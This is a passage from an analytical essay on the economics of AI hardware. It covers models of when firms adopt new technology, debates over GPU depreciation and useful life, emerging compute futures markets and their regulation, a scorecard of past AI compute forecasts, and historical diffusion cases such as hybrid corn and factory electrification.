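If θ₁ is 70% and θ₀ is 40%, each good result multiplies the odds by 1.75 and each bad one halves them. Suppose two firms each require 80% confidence, or odds of 4 to 1, before adopting. A firm that starts at 50% needs three good results in a row, and one that starts at 20% needs five. Both firms will eventually adopt a profitable technology if the evidence keeps coming, but a firm can also adopt an unprofitable one after a lucky run of results.

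Later models made different assumptions about how firms get information. If each piece of information costs money, a skeptical firm may stop gathering it and permanently reject a profitable technology. Firms that can gather and evaluate more information learn faster but also require more confidence before adopting, so they may adopt later. If firms can watch their competitors try the technology, each would prefer that another firm go first.

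Balcer and Lippman (1984) modeled a firm that knows what today's version of a technology is worth but not when a better one will arrive. The firm upgrades when the best available version is far enough ahead of the one it owns, and the announcement of a new discovery can make it wait. By this logic, an early announcement of Nvidia's next generation of chips could reduce orders for the current one.

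Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) treated both the timing and the size of improvements as uncertain. They found that a firm that can adopt only once should wait for a more valuable technology than a simple cost-benefit comparison would require. Ulrich Doraszelski later extended the model to distinguish the invention of a technology from its further improvement, and offered the distinction as an explanation for long delays in adopting new steelmaking technology. The basic oxygen furnace dates from 1949, but no major American steel producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for 80% of American steel capacity.

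Most accelerator buyers will buy again, which affects when they should buy. Smith and Ulu (2012), in *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality*, compare buyers who can buy only once with buyers who can upgrade. In one of their examples, a buyer owns a machine worth 1 per period and has three periods left. A machine worth 2.8 per period costs 3 now. A machine worth 2 per period will be free in the second period, and one worth 3 will be free in the third.

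- A buyer limited to one purchase should buy now. That gives 3 × 2.8 − 3 = 5.4, while waiting gives at most 5.
- A buyer who can upgrade should wait. Buying now and upgrading in the last period gives 5.6, but waiting and then taking each free machine gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

Better technology doesn't always speed up adoption in the short run. If the second-period machine were worth only 1, both buyers would do best to buy now. Improving it to 2 benefits the buyer who can upgrade but delays the first purchase. Smith and Ulu show that even an improvement in the version on sale today can discourage people from buying it, because future versions may depend on the current one.

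However, a repeat buyer should always buy a machine that will pay for itself before the next generation arrives, no matter how good that generation will be. About two years separated the H100 from the first Blackwell chips. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour, an H100 that is never idle earns about $20,600 a year. That would repay a $30,000 chip in a year and a half, but if the server and network brought the total to $50,000, repayment would take 2.4 years. Whether a buyer can safely ignore the next generation may therefore depend on what the server and network cost.

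### What the shape of the curve can reveal

If disagreement and imitation both produce S-curves, a forecaster needs a way to tell them apart. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, analyzes three ways earlier adopters can affect later ones. Under contagion, a firm adopts after coming into contact with a user. Under social influence, it adopts once enough other firms have done so. Under social learning, it adopts once other users' results have convinced it. Young lets firms differ from one another in each model and finds that each process still gives the adoption curve distinctive features.

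To look for contagion, a forecaster can take the yearly rate at which the remaining firms adopt and divide it by the share that already has the technology. If adoption spreads only by contagion and every firm is equally susceptible, this ratio stays constant. If some firms are more susceptible, they tend to adopt first and the ratio falls. Contagion alone cannot make the ratio rise, but social influence can, for example if many firms are waiting for the technology to reach the same level of popularity. Under social learning, evidence accumulates with every year of use, so adoption can speed up even while the number of users hardly changes.

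In the example where firms differ only in their expectations, the ratio rises from about 1.1 in the first year to 2.6 in the fourth. A forecaster could correctly rule out contagion as the only cause, but could not tell whether the firms disagreed about prices or influenced one another in some other way.

Real data are also much less precise. If a survey put the initial share at 5% instead of 7%, the ratio for the first year would be 1.3, and the increase from the first year to the second would disappear. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, show that social learning and differences in firms' thresholds can each explain the typical geographic pattern of adoption, and conclude that researchers need other information to measure how much each contributes. So Young's method can sometimes rule out an explanation, but a good fit to the curve is weak evidence for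 the explanations that remain.

Accelerator shipments are an especially poor test, because a jump in supply can make the ratio rise whatever buyers believe.

### Reasons to buy early

Rivalry can outweigh the benefits of waiting. In a 1981 model by Jennifer Reinganum, two competing firms decide when to adopt a technology whose cost is falling. For illustration, suppose each firm earns $10 million a year if neither has an AI cluster and $14 million if both do. If only one has a cluster, it earns $20 million and the other earns $9 million. The interest rate is 10%, and the price of a cluster falls continuously at a rate of 0.4 a year, or 33% annually.

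If both firms could commit to a purchase date in advance, the first would buy when the price reached $20 million, because it gains $10 million a year and 10/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20. The second gains $5 million a year, so it would wait until the price fell to $10 million. But the first firm does better overall, so each wants to be first. Fudenberg and Tirole showed in 1985 that if neither can commit, each will try to buy just before the other, until going first is no better than going second. In this example, the first purchase then happens about 20 months earlier, at a price of about $39 million. An AI developer may have similar reasons to pay a high price for chips if it expects the first company with a new product to win most of the customers.

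Scarcity also lowers the threshold. If a firm expects the price to rise by 10% over the next year, g is −10%, which cancels a 10% interest rate. The threshold is then zero, and the firm should buy a chip if it expects any gain from it. Such expectations can be partly self-fulfilling, because firms that order early to avoid a shortage make it worse.

Sellers may also take away the benefits of waiting. Cabral and Dezső (2006), in *Technology Adoption with Multiple Alternative Designs and the Option to Wait*, model a buyer choosing among competing designs that may improve. With two sellers, a buyer who waits gains only if both designs improve. If just one does, its owner raises the price by the full value of the improvement, so the buyer does best to choose a design immediately. With three sellers, two designs may improve and their owners compete on price, which can make waiting worthwhile.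 If each design independently has a 50% chance of improving, the chance that at least two improve is 25% with two sellers and 50% with three.

Nvidia dominates the accelerator market, so buyers who wait for a better chip may find that its higher price offsets most of its extra value. More competition from Google or AMD would make waiting more attractive and could slow purchases for a while.

### How long does a GPU stay useful?

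Since late 2025, investors and chip owners have argued publicly about how quickly GPUs lose their value. The argument began with depreciation, the accounting method that spreads an asset's cost over its expected useful life. If a company spreads the cost of a $30,000 chip evenly over six years, it records an expense of $5,000 a year. If it uses three years instead, the expense is $10,000 a year and reported profits are lower, although the company has spent the same cash.

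Large cloud companies used to assume that servers lasted three or four years and now mostly assume five or six (Cooper, *Hyperscaler depreciation*, 2026). In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster development of AI technology, while Meta extended that of most of its servers to five and a half years. Microsoft has since lengthened its data centers' lifespans (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, 2026). Lenders to CoreWeave, a large neocloud, accepted a six-year schedule with no resale value at the end (Cape Fear Advisors, *The Second Contract*, 2026).

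These assumptions would affect when firms buy chips if firms based their plans on them. Under the waiting rule, the threshold is $8,000 for a chip that loses a sixth of its value in the first year and $13,000 for one that loses a third. The firm that gains $12,000 a year would buy in the first case and wait in the second.

The investor Michael Burry argues that the longer useful lives are unrealistic and estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia now introduces a new architecture roughly every year. In 2024 an unnamed Google engineer put the service life of a data center GPU at one to three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

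Falling prices for new chips support part of Burry's case. If the price of a unit of performance falls by 33% a year, replacing the computing capacity of a $30,000 chip costs about $9,000 after three years. A company that depreciates the chip evenly over six years would still value it at $15,000 in its accounts.

Replacement cost also falls fastest at the start, by about $10,000 in the first year and only $1,300 in the sixth, while the company records $5,000 of depreciation every year. In a fleet of constant size, the errors on new and old chips would roughly cancel out. But most chips in a fast-growing fleet are young, so the company would record too little depreciation even if every chip lasted exactly six years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, makes a similar argument about earning power and concludes that reported profits are currently overstated, though not because six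 years is too long a lifespan to assume.

Cooper rejects Burry's suggestion of fraud. Accounting rules define an asset's useful life as the time a company expects to use it, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip. A company that planned to sell its $30,000 chips for $15,000 after three years would record $5,000 a year, the same as one that planned to scrap them after six years. Companies that choose too long a life eventually have to report the loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it retired early.

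The strongest evidence against a three-year life is that companies keep using old chips for much longer. Zeoli reports that Microsoft's cloud retired Nvidia's V100 after eight years and that Google's shut down its last P100s in September 2026 after about nine. The chips still worked. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year for H100s comes from a training run in which Meta counted interruptions, most of which a restart can fix. At one American supercomputing center, the yearly replacement rate was 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s. These rates are based on the replacement of only four A100s and two H100s, so the H100 rate in particular is uncertain, but even a rate several times higher would leave most of the chips running after six years.

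Old chips also continue to earn money. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, pointed out in reply to Burry that six-year-old A100s were still fully utilized. In August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed a rental contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the model came out, though some of the chips may have been made later.

In late 2025, CoreWeave also renewed the rental of a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price. H100 contract prices were near their low point then, so the renewal was probably not typical. Cape Fear Advisors recommends checking how much the two parties to any such renewal depend on each other. Microsoft, for example, provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

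Rents in 2026 are harder to interpret. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that between the start of the year and October, the H200's rent rose 143% and the B200's rose 111%, according to 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026). But in the first quarter, the B200's rent had fallen to about 23% below its starting level. Someone who judged the B200's value by its rent would have put it 2.7 times as high in October as at that low.

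A high rent shows that a chip is useful now, but its resale value depends on future rents. At the October price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in $24,000 a year. If that rent lasted three years, the income would be worth about $60,000 today at a 10% interest rate, before operating costs. If the rent dropped to $1 after the first year, the income would be worth about $36,000. Investors who agree on the current rent can therefore disagree widely about the chip's value if they expect different future rents.

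Actual resale prices would help, but the market for used AI chips is thin. Cape Fear Advisors found that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds prevent them from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Much older chips are resold. According to 华商网, hobbyists now use the V100 for language models, and versions with more memory sell for about $200 more.

Better algorithms may extend the lives of old chips by making useful models small enough to run on them. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models already has this effect. It estimates that a company running such a model on rented hardware can produce a million tokens for $0.12 to $0.35 if the hardware is never idle. Most companies leave rented chips idle some of the time, so they would pay more per token. Ornn sells data on computing prices, which gives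 it a commercial interest in this market.

The evidence through 2026 clearly contradicts the claim that data center GPUs are useful for only one to three years, but it does much less to support the assumption that they lose value evenly over six. A shortage of new chips has propped up rents for old ones, so a better test will come when buyers can get as many new chips as they want. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that better software will keep old hardware productive. That could be true even if old chips lose most of their market value, as Rajgopal (2026) emphasizes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* An owner may still find a chip worth running long after its resale price has fallen.

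### What pooled data hide

Sales figures combine the decisions of firms with different expectations. For example, suppose 1,000 firms would each gain $12,000 a year from the $30,000 chip. If half expect the price to fall by 20% and half expect 40%, only the 500 firms expecting the smaller fall buy. A forecaster who knew only the average expectation of 30% would calculate a threshold of exactly $12,000 and predict 1,000 sales.

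Another forecaster, who saw only the 500 sales, might conclude that the other firms had little use for the chip. A price guarantee would test this. If the seller promised to refund any price cut over the next year, firms waiting for a lower price would buy immediately, while firms with no use for the chip would still not buy.

Researchers could separate the two groups more cheaply with surveys. Every year, they could ask the same firms what a given amount of computing is worth to them, what they expect it to cost in twelve months and when they plan to buy. The researchers could then check whether firms that expected steeper price cuts bought later than others with similar needs. The largest buyers' answers would be less reliable, because these buyers negotiate directly with Nvidia and may want to seem more willing to wait than they are.

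Orders are harder to fake than stated expectations. The date of an order is a better guide to a buyer's intentions than the delivery date, which depends on supply. The length of a rental contract is also a clue, since a firm that expects rents to fall will avoid a long commitment. In Cape Fear Advisors' earlier comparison, short contracts cost more than twice as much per megawatt as any five-year one. A firm that pays that premium either expects much lower rents soon or needs the chips only briefly, and a forecaster would have to find out which.

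Companies could also publish what they do with their old chips. Rajgopal tried to reconstruct Meta's chip fleet from public data, choosing Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. Rajgopal argues that Meta should publish a fleet table that investors can audit. If such tables listed chips by year of purchase and retirement, forecasters could compare how long each company keeps its chips with the useful life it assumes in its accounts.

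## Futures prices and expert panels as forecasts

Surveys and orders show what individual firms expect, and a market can combine those expectations into a single price. A forward price is one that two parties agree on today for delivery or settlement later, and a futures contract is a standardized forward traded on an exchange. If traders can buy and sell contracts on next year's GPU rents, the price contains information about the rents they expect. Expert panels are an older way to pool beliefs, and some of their forecasts about AI computing are now old enough to check.

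### How a market averages beliefs

Suppose that trader i expects a rent of m_i next year and buys w_i contracts for each dollar by which m_i exceeds the forward price F. A trader who expects less than F sells contracts by the same rule. Other companies trade only to hedge, or protect themselves against price changes. Let H be the number of contracts that hedgers sell, minus the number they buy. Purchases must equal sales, so

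Σ w_i(m_i − F) = H

and solving for F gives

F = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i − H / Σ w_i

The first term is an average of traders' beliefs, weighted toward those with more money or more appetite for risk. The second term is the risk premium, the discount speculators require to take on the hedgers' risk.

In a hypothetical market, optimists expect a rent of $3.00 an hour and pessimists expect $2.00. For each dollar of expected gain, the optimists together buy 2,000 contracts and the pessimists together sell 1,000, so the price settles at the weighted average of their beliefs, $2.67. If cloud companies then sell 300 contracts to protect their income, the price falls 10 cents to $2.57, even though nobody in the market expects that rent.

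At that price the pessimists want to sell 567 contracts. But futures traders have to deposit money against possible losses, and exchanges often cap the size of a position. If the pessimists could sell only 200 contracts, the price would rise to $2.75. A minority that turns out to be right may therefore have little effect on the price. It can also run out of money if the price moves against it before the contract settles.

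The same problem affects prediction markets, where a contract typically pays $1 if an event happens. Suppose 70 traders see a 55% chance that H100 rents will end the year above $3, another 30 see a 5% chance, and each has $100 to bet. The average belief is 40%, but the price settles at 55 cents because the pessimists spend all their money before they can push it lower.

Prices are also unreliable when few people trade. If the best offer to buy is $2.30 and the best offer to sell is $2.70, the latest trade could have happened at either price. The reported price can then jump 17% without anyone changing their mind.

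### Why storage matters

Because gold can be stored, its forward price is tied to its current price, called the spot price. If gold costs $2,000 and the interest rate is 5%, the one-year forward price should be about $2,100 plus the cost of storage. If it were $2,300, a trader could borrow $2,000, buy gold, agree to sell it at the forward price and make an almost riskless profit. Traders would keep doing this until the gap closed. Gold's forward price therefore contains little information about expectations that isn't already in its spot price.

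GPU time can't be stored, so a trader cannot buy cheap hours during a glut and deliver them during a shortage. The usual pricing formula therefore doesn't apply to compute, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. With a spot rent of $2.74, the one-year forward could be $1.50 or $5.00 without giving anyone a riskless profit from storage. This means compute forwards can reveal more about expectations than gold forwards can, but they also leave more room for error, because traders can't correct a mistaken price by storing compute.

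The chips themselves last for years, which creates a looser link. An investor could buy the hypothetical $50,000 accelerator and sell futures on its next 36 months of rent. At a forward price of $2.35 an hour for every month, a chip in constant use would earn about $58,600 after electricity, or $51,000 in today's money at a 10% interest rate. That covers the hardware, and the investor would still own the chip. Many investors doing this would push forward prices down, but only as fast as they could obtain and install chips. Low forward prices would discourage new purchases but wouldn't remove chips already running, so this link limits how high distant forward prices can go much more than how low they can fall.

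In *AI Token Futures Market*, Xing (2026) considers electricity the closest precedent for token futures, since it is also hard to store and has mature futures markets. In Bessembinder and Lemmon's 2002 model of those markets, the forward price is below the expected spot price when demand is low and fairly steady, but the premium rises when demand is high or volatile, because buyers then fear price spikes. If compute behaves similarly, its forward prices will tend to underpredict spot prices in a glut and overpredict them in a shortage, so a forecaster can't correct them by adding the same risk premium every year.

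### Reading a decline from a forward curve

A forward curve shows forward prices for a series of future dates. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour today and the one-year forward price is $2.00.

| Assumption about the risk premium | Expected rent in a year | Expected decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | 27% |
| Sellers accept 10% less than the expected rent | $2.22 | 19% |
| Buyers pay 10% more than the expected rent | $1.82 | 34% |

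Even with modest assumed premiums, the same forward price is consistent with expected rent declines of 19% to 34%. The expected rents are also means, so a small chance of a very high rent raises them. If the logarithm of next year's rent is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a mean of $2.22 corresponds to a median of $1.96.

Even without a futures market, forecasters can build a rough forward curve from rental prices. If a one-year rental costs $2.35 an hour and a two-year rental costs $2.10, the implied rate for the second year is 2 × $2.10 − $2.35 = $1.85, ignoring interest. Silicon Data, which tracks GPU prices, publishes a similar curve. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company applies financial modeling to rental data to estimate the cost of locking in capacity and the implied forward rates. A modeled curve does not carry the same information as futures prices,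 at which people have risked money on a future date.

Long rentals also include a discount for commitment. If that discount took 5 cents off the two-year rate in the example, the implied second-year rate without it would be $1.95, and the expected decline would shrink from 21% to 17%. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a claim that the seller may fail to honor, on a good that becomes obsolete as new chips arrive. A customer should therefore pay less for capacity reserved from a cloud company that might go bankrupt, even if rents are not expected to fall.

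A market is in backwardation when forward prices are below the spot price. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* explains that in compute this means capacity is scarce now and traders expect supply to catch up and chips to improve. These expectations can be wrong. A forward price agreed in October 2025 for March 2026 would probably have been below $1.70, the price of one-year contracts at the time. H100 rents then rose unexpectedly, and the March price in SemiAnalysis's survey was $2.35.

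### The contracts and the regulator

CME Group, the largest American futures exchange operator, planned to start trading two compute futures contracts on October 5, 2026. One follows Silicon Data's index of H100 rents and the other its index of B200 rents. *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (CME Group, 2026) sets the size of each contract at 730 GPU-hours, about a month of continuous use, with settlement in cash. A one-cent change in the hourly price changes a contract's value by $7.30. Traders could buy or sell contracts for any of the next 36 months.

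Data center operators could sell GPU rental futures to lock in their income, and AI developers could buy them to cap their costs (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). Suppose a developer will need 1,000 H100s in March and buys 1,000 March contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index settles at $3.00, the contracts pay $365,000. That covers the extra cost if the developer's own rent also rises by 50 cents. If its rent rises by 70 cents, the extra cost is $511,000 and the hedge falls $146,000 short. Such gaps are likely because rents vary by location and contract terms, and indexes for the same chip differ.

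The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, had not approved the contracts by the planned date. In August it published the *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), which describes futures as a way to combine traders' views about the scale of AI demand. But the CFTC doubted that compute was standardized and liquid enough yet. It believed that most spending on compute happens in private deals, and asked whether exchanges should be allowed to settle contracts against prices the CFTC may be unable to verify.

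Manipulation is a particular worry because some published price series rely on rates that cloud providers post themselves. A provider that had sold 10,000 CME contracts would gain $73,000 for every cent the index fell. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, note that the CFTC asked how to stop a provider from influencing a settlement by changing its posted rates or by moving capacity to or from a venue that feeds the index. Standardization and liquidity also affect whether a futures market can survive. Xing assesses AI tokens against five conditions for a successful futures contract and finds that they meet the price volatility condition least well, because token prices had mostly fallen. GPU rents have been volatile enough in 2026, so the CFTC's doubts concern the other conditions.

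CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). Kalshi had launched contracts on B200, H200 and A100 rents on July 14. They run for up to a year and settle against Ornn's index, according to *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different* (Smalera, 2026).

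The CFTC extended its review of the CME contracts to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" and its open consultation, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). The agency had received more than 100 responses to the consultation by late October, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). No public report of a decision had appeared by early December.

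Several competitors have similar plans. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) announced GPU futures with Ornn in May, and Architect Financial Technologies said it would open a futures exchange for compute. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Nodal Exchange followed in September with a plan based on an index of Hopper and Blackwell rents from the data company Compute Desk. The rival contracts use different benchmarks (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). Having several contracts could attract more kinds of hedgers, but it could also split trading among thin markets with less reliable prices.

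### What futures prices leave out

A futures price is a poor guide to how many chips companies will install. If the forward curve implies that rents will fall by 27%, traders may expect many new chips or a sharp drop in demand, and the installed base would be very different in the two cases. Bandi (2026) similarly argues in *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* that the price of compute reflects both the cost of building and running data centers and the value of the work they do. A forecaster needs shipment data or companies' spending plans to distinguish growing supply from falling demand.

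The contracts also cover only chips already on the market. The last of CME's 36 months would fall in late 2029, when the H100 will be seven years old and buyers may have moved on from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. An H100 forward curve cannot show what a future chip will cost at launch or how much faster it will be. If the H100 curve falls much faster than the B200 curve, traders probably expect the H100 to become obsolete. If both curves fall equally fast, traders may expect weak demand, a glut or a cheap new generation that competes with both chips.

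Rents matter less to some of the largest buyers. Smalera argues that leading AI companies had already signed long contracts that insulate them from the prices Kalshi tracks. MBI Deep Dives gives the example of Meta, which uses its chips to earn advertising revenue and improve its models. Meta could sensibly keep buying chips while the forward curve pointed down if the chips were worth more to it than the market rent. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence that the largest companies will stop investing.

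### Four forecasts of AI computing

Compute futures have almost no track record. Any one-year contract from Kalshi's launch would settle in the summer of 2027 at the earliest. Human forecasts go back further, and four of them are directly about hardware, efficiency or spending.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025.

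The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on earlier short-term questions, and others were specialists in AI and other risks. In one question, participants forecast the cost of the computing for the largest AI experiment. The median superforecaster predicted about $35 million by the end of 2024 and about $100 million by the end of 2030, while AI experts tended to give higher figures.

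Also in 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser published *AI and Compute* at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The compute used in record-breaking training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Lohn and Musser argued that costs, chip supply and engineering problems would make this pace impossible to sustain. They calculated that, if it had continued, by about 2026 a single training run would have cost more than the annual GDP of the United States.

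The most recent of the four is the compute forecast that Romeo Dean wrote for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year.

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Doubling time of computing per dollar | 2.5 years | 1.7 to 2.0 years |
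| Cotra | Halving time of compute needed for a result | 2 to 3 years | 8 to 13 months |
| Cotra | Cost of the largest training run, 2025 | $1 billion | About $490 million |
| Tournament superforecasters | Cost of the largest experiment by end of 2024 | About $35 million | At least $191 million |
| CSET | Doubling time of the largest training runs | Longer than 3.4 months | About 6 months |
| *AI 2027* | Global compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 18 million, on a steady path | 16 million running, 20 million sold |

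The first two observed ranges come from the hardware and pretraining studies discussed earlier. The $490 million is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run of 2025, and the $191 million is the Stanford AI Index's estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in late 2023. Both are outsiders' estimates, and some companies may have spent more on runs they never described.

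### Errors about technology and errors about spending

Cotra's forecast of training compute was more accurate than the assumptions behind it. Cotra started from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. Two doublings by 2025 would raise that to 4 × 10^17, so a $1 billion run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. Its developer, xAI, spent about half as much as Cotra expected but got roughly 2.5 times as much computing per dollar, so the two errors nearly canceled out. Part of the error in computing per dollar may reflect differences in how costs were counted in the two estimates.

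The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. At Cotra's assumed rates, five years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given result 3- to 6-fold. Pretraining gains of 1.9- to 2.8-fold a year would cut it 25- to 170-fold over the same five years. The comparison is rough, because the pretraining figures come from smaller models and older periods, and Cotra was estimating progress toward a much more capable system. But the gap is too large for the choice of years to explain.

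The superforecasters' main error about compute was underestimating spending. A year before the 2024 deadline, Gemini Ultra had already cost more than five times their median forecast for 2024 and almost twice their median for 2030. They were also badly informed about current spending. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and the AI Index later estimated the cost at $78 million. The forecasters could not have known this, because OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023.

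Superforecasters and AI experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

CSET was right that the old pace of doubling every 3.4 months would end. The compute used in the largest known training runs grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025. At the old pace, it would have grown about 270,000-fold. But it still grew more than fourfold a year, so a reader who took the report as a sign that compute would soon stop driving progress would have been wrong.

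Xing puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million, so spending on the largest run rose about 107-fold while computing per dollar rose about 15-fold. Measured in logarithms, higher spending accounts for almost two-thirds of the growth in training compute, so a perfect forecast of chip prices would still have missed most of it.

The *AI 2027* forecast has been close so far, but its test has been easier because many of the chips that arrived in 2025 were already on order when Dean wrote the forecast. If the compute in use kept growing at its latest rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 108 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, slightly above the forecast.

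Dean also predicts that the leading company will have 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by then, or 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. This prediction is harder to meet. OpenAI had about 11% of the cumulative total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. To reach that range, its compute would have to grow 2.9- to 3.4-fold a year for two years. That growth depends at least as much on how much money OpenAI can raise as on how good the next chips are.

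## How well earlier technologies predict the spread of AI

Markets and expert panels have made only a few years of forecasts about AI hardware, but economists have records of other technologies going back two centuries. Anyone who uses those records to forecast the spread of AI must assume that earlier technologies spread in regular ways and that AI chips and algorithms resemble them. If both assumptions are true, AI should spread at similar rates.

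### Hybrid corn

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred strains, and the hybrids yield roughly 15–20% more than ordinary corn. In Iowa, the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why other states were later and slower, using data from 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each one:

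P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the share of acreage planted with hybrids after t years, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b is the slope, and a sets the curve's position in time. The share takes 4.4/b years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | Slope b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | About 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
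| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Alabama | About 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

Southern farmers started planting hybrid corn late mainly because they had no suitable seed. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each region's growing season and pests, and seed companies first entered the areas where they expected the largest profits. Although the key invention came from Connecticut, commercial production grew rapidly in the Corn Belt.

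Profit also helped explain the slopes. A 20% gain adds 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 4 on land that yields 20. In one of Griliches's regressions, which explained 69% of the variation among districts, the higher-yielding area would adopt about 69% faster than the other if farms in both planted the same acreage of corn. Farms with more acres of corn also adopted faster.

Sociologists had emphasized farmers' education, personality and social status in explaining the spread of hybrid corn. Griliches found that an index of living standards added nothing significant. But he conceded in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that poor farmers usually had poor corn land, which made it hard to separate the effect of living standards from the effect of the land.

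These curves fit the data more closely than a forecast made at the time could have. Griliches chose each ceiling after seeing the data, by trying values until the transformed curve looked straight, and left out shares below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling. A forecaster in 1948 who applied Iowa's slope to Alabama would have expected the state to reach 90% of its ceiling in 1952, more than four years too early. Profitability also explained differences between places much better than changes over time. In Kansas, corn prices, seed prices and recent yields explained almost none of the yearly changes, because the upward trend accounted for nearly all of them.

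### Rebuilding factories for electric motors

A farmer could try hybrid seed on a few acres without changing anything else, but factories had to change much more to benefit from electricity. In a 1990 paper, the economic historian Paul David used the factories' experience to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Around 1900, about two decades after the first power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to David's figures, cited in fasterplease's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

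In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through long shafts and belts. Many owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, an arrangement called group drive. The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, construct lighter single-story buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

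David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in factory electrification to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam plant costs $10,000 a year to run, while an electric one costs $6,000 a year to run and $60,000 to build. At 10% interest, the construction cost is equivalent to $6,000 a year, so replacing a working steam plant would save $4,000 a year in running costs but add $6,000 a year in construction costs. Someone who needed a new factory anyway would choose electricity unless a steam plant cost at least $40,000 less to build.

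Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, after power became cheaper and as companies built many new plants. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labor and capital, grew by more than 5% a year in that decade, compared with less than 1% a year over the previous three decades. David and Wright credit this faster growth to both electrification and a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration ended.

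Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, tested similar explanations on 714 individual cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share of textile producers using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Even so, mills with water power were slower to switch than those with steam, probably because they had more invested in their old equipment. Corporations, which could raise money more easily, were more likely to switch than partnerships or individual owners. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to switch, but only if they were within 30 kilometers of it.

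The speed also varied greatly between sectors. When electricity supplied almost 80% of factory power in 1930, only 10% of American farms had it.

### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, for 15 technologies across 166 countries. Use of a technology typically grows fast at first and then more slowly, so they inferred the date of adoption from how sharply each country's growth curve bent.

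The average lag was 45 years. In their 2008 draft, where the average was 47 years, Comin and Hobijn reported a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. The lag for a new technology is therefore hard to forecast, because it depends largely on the technology itself.

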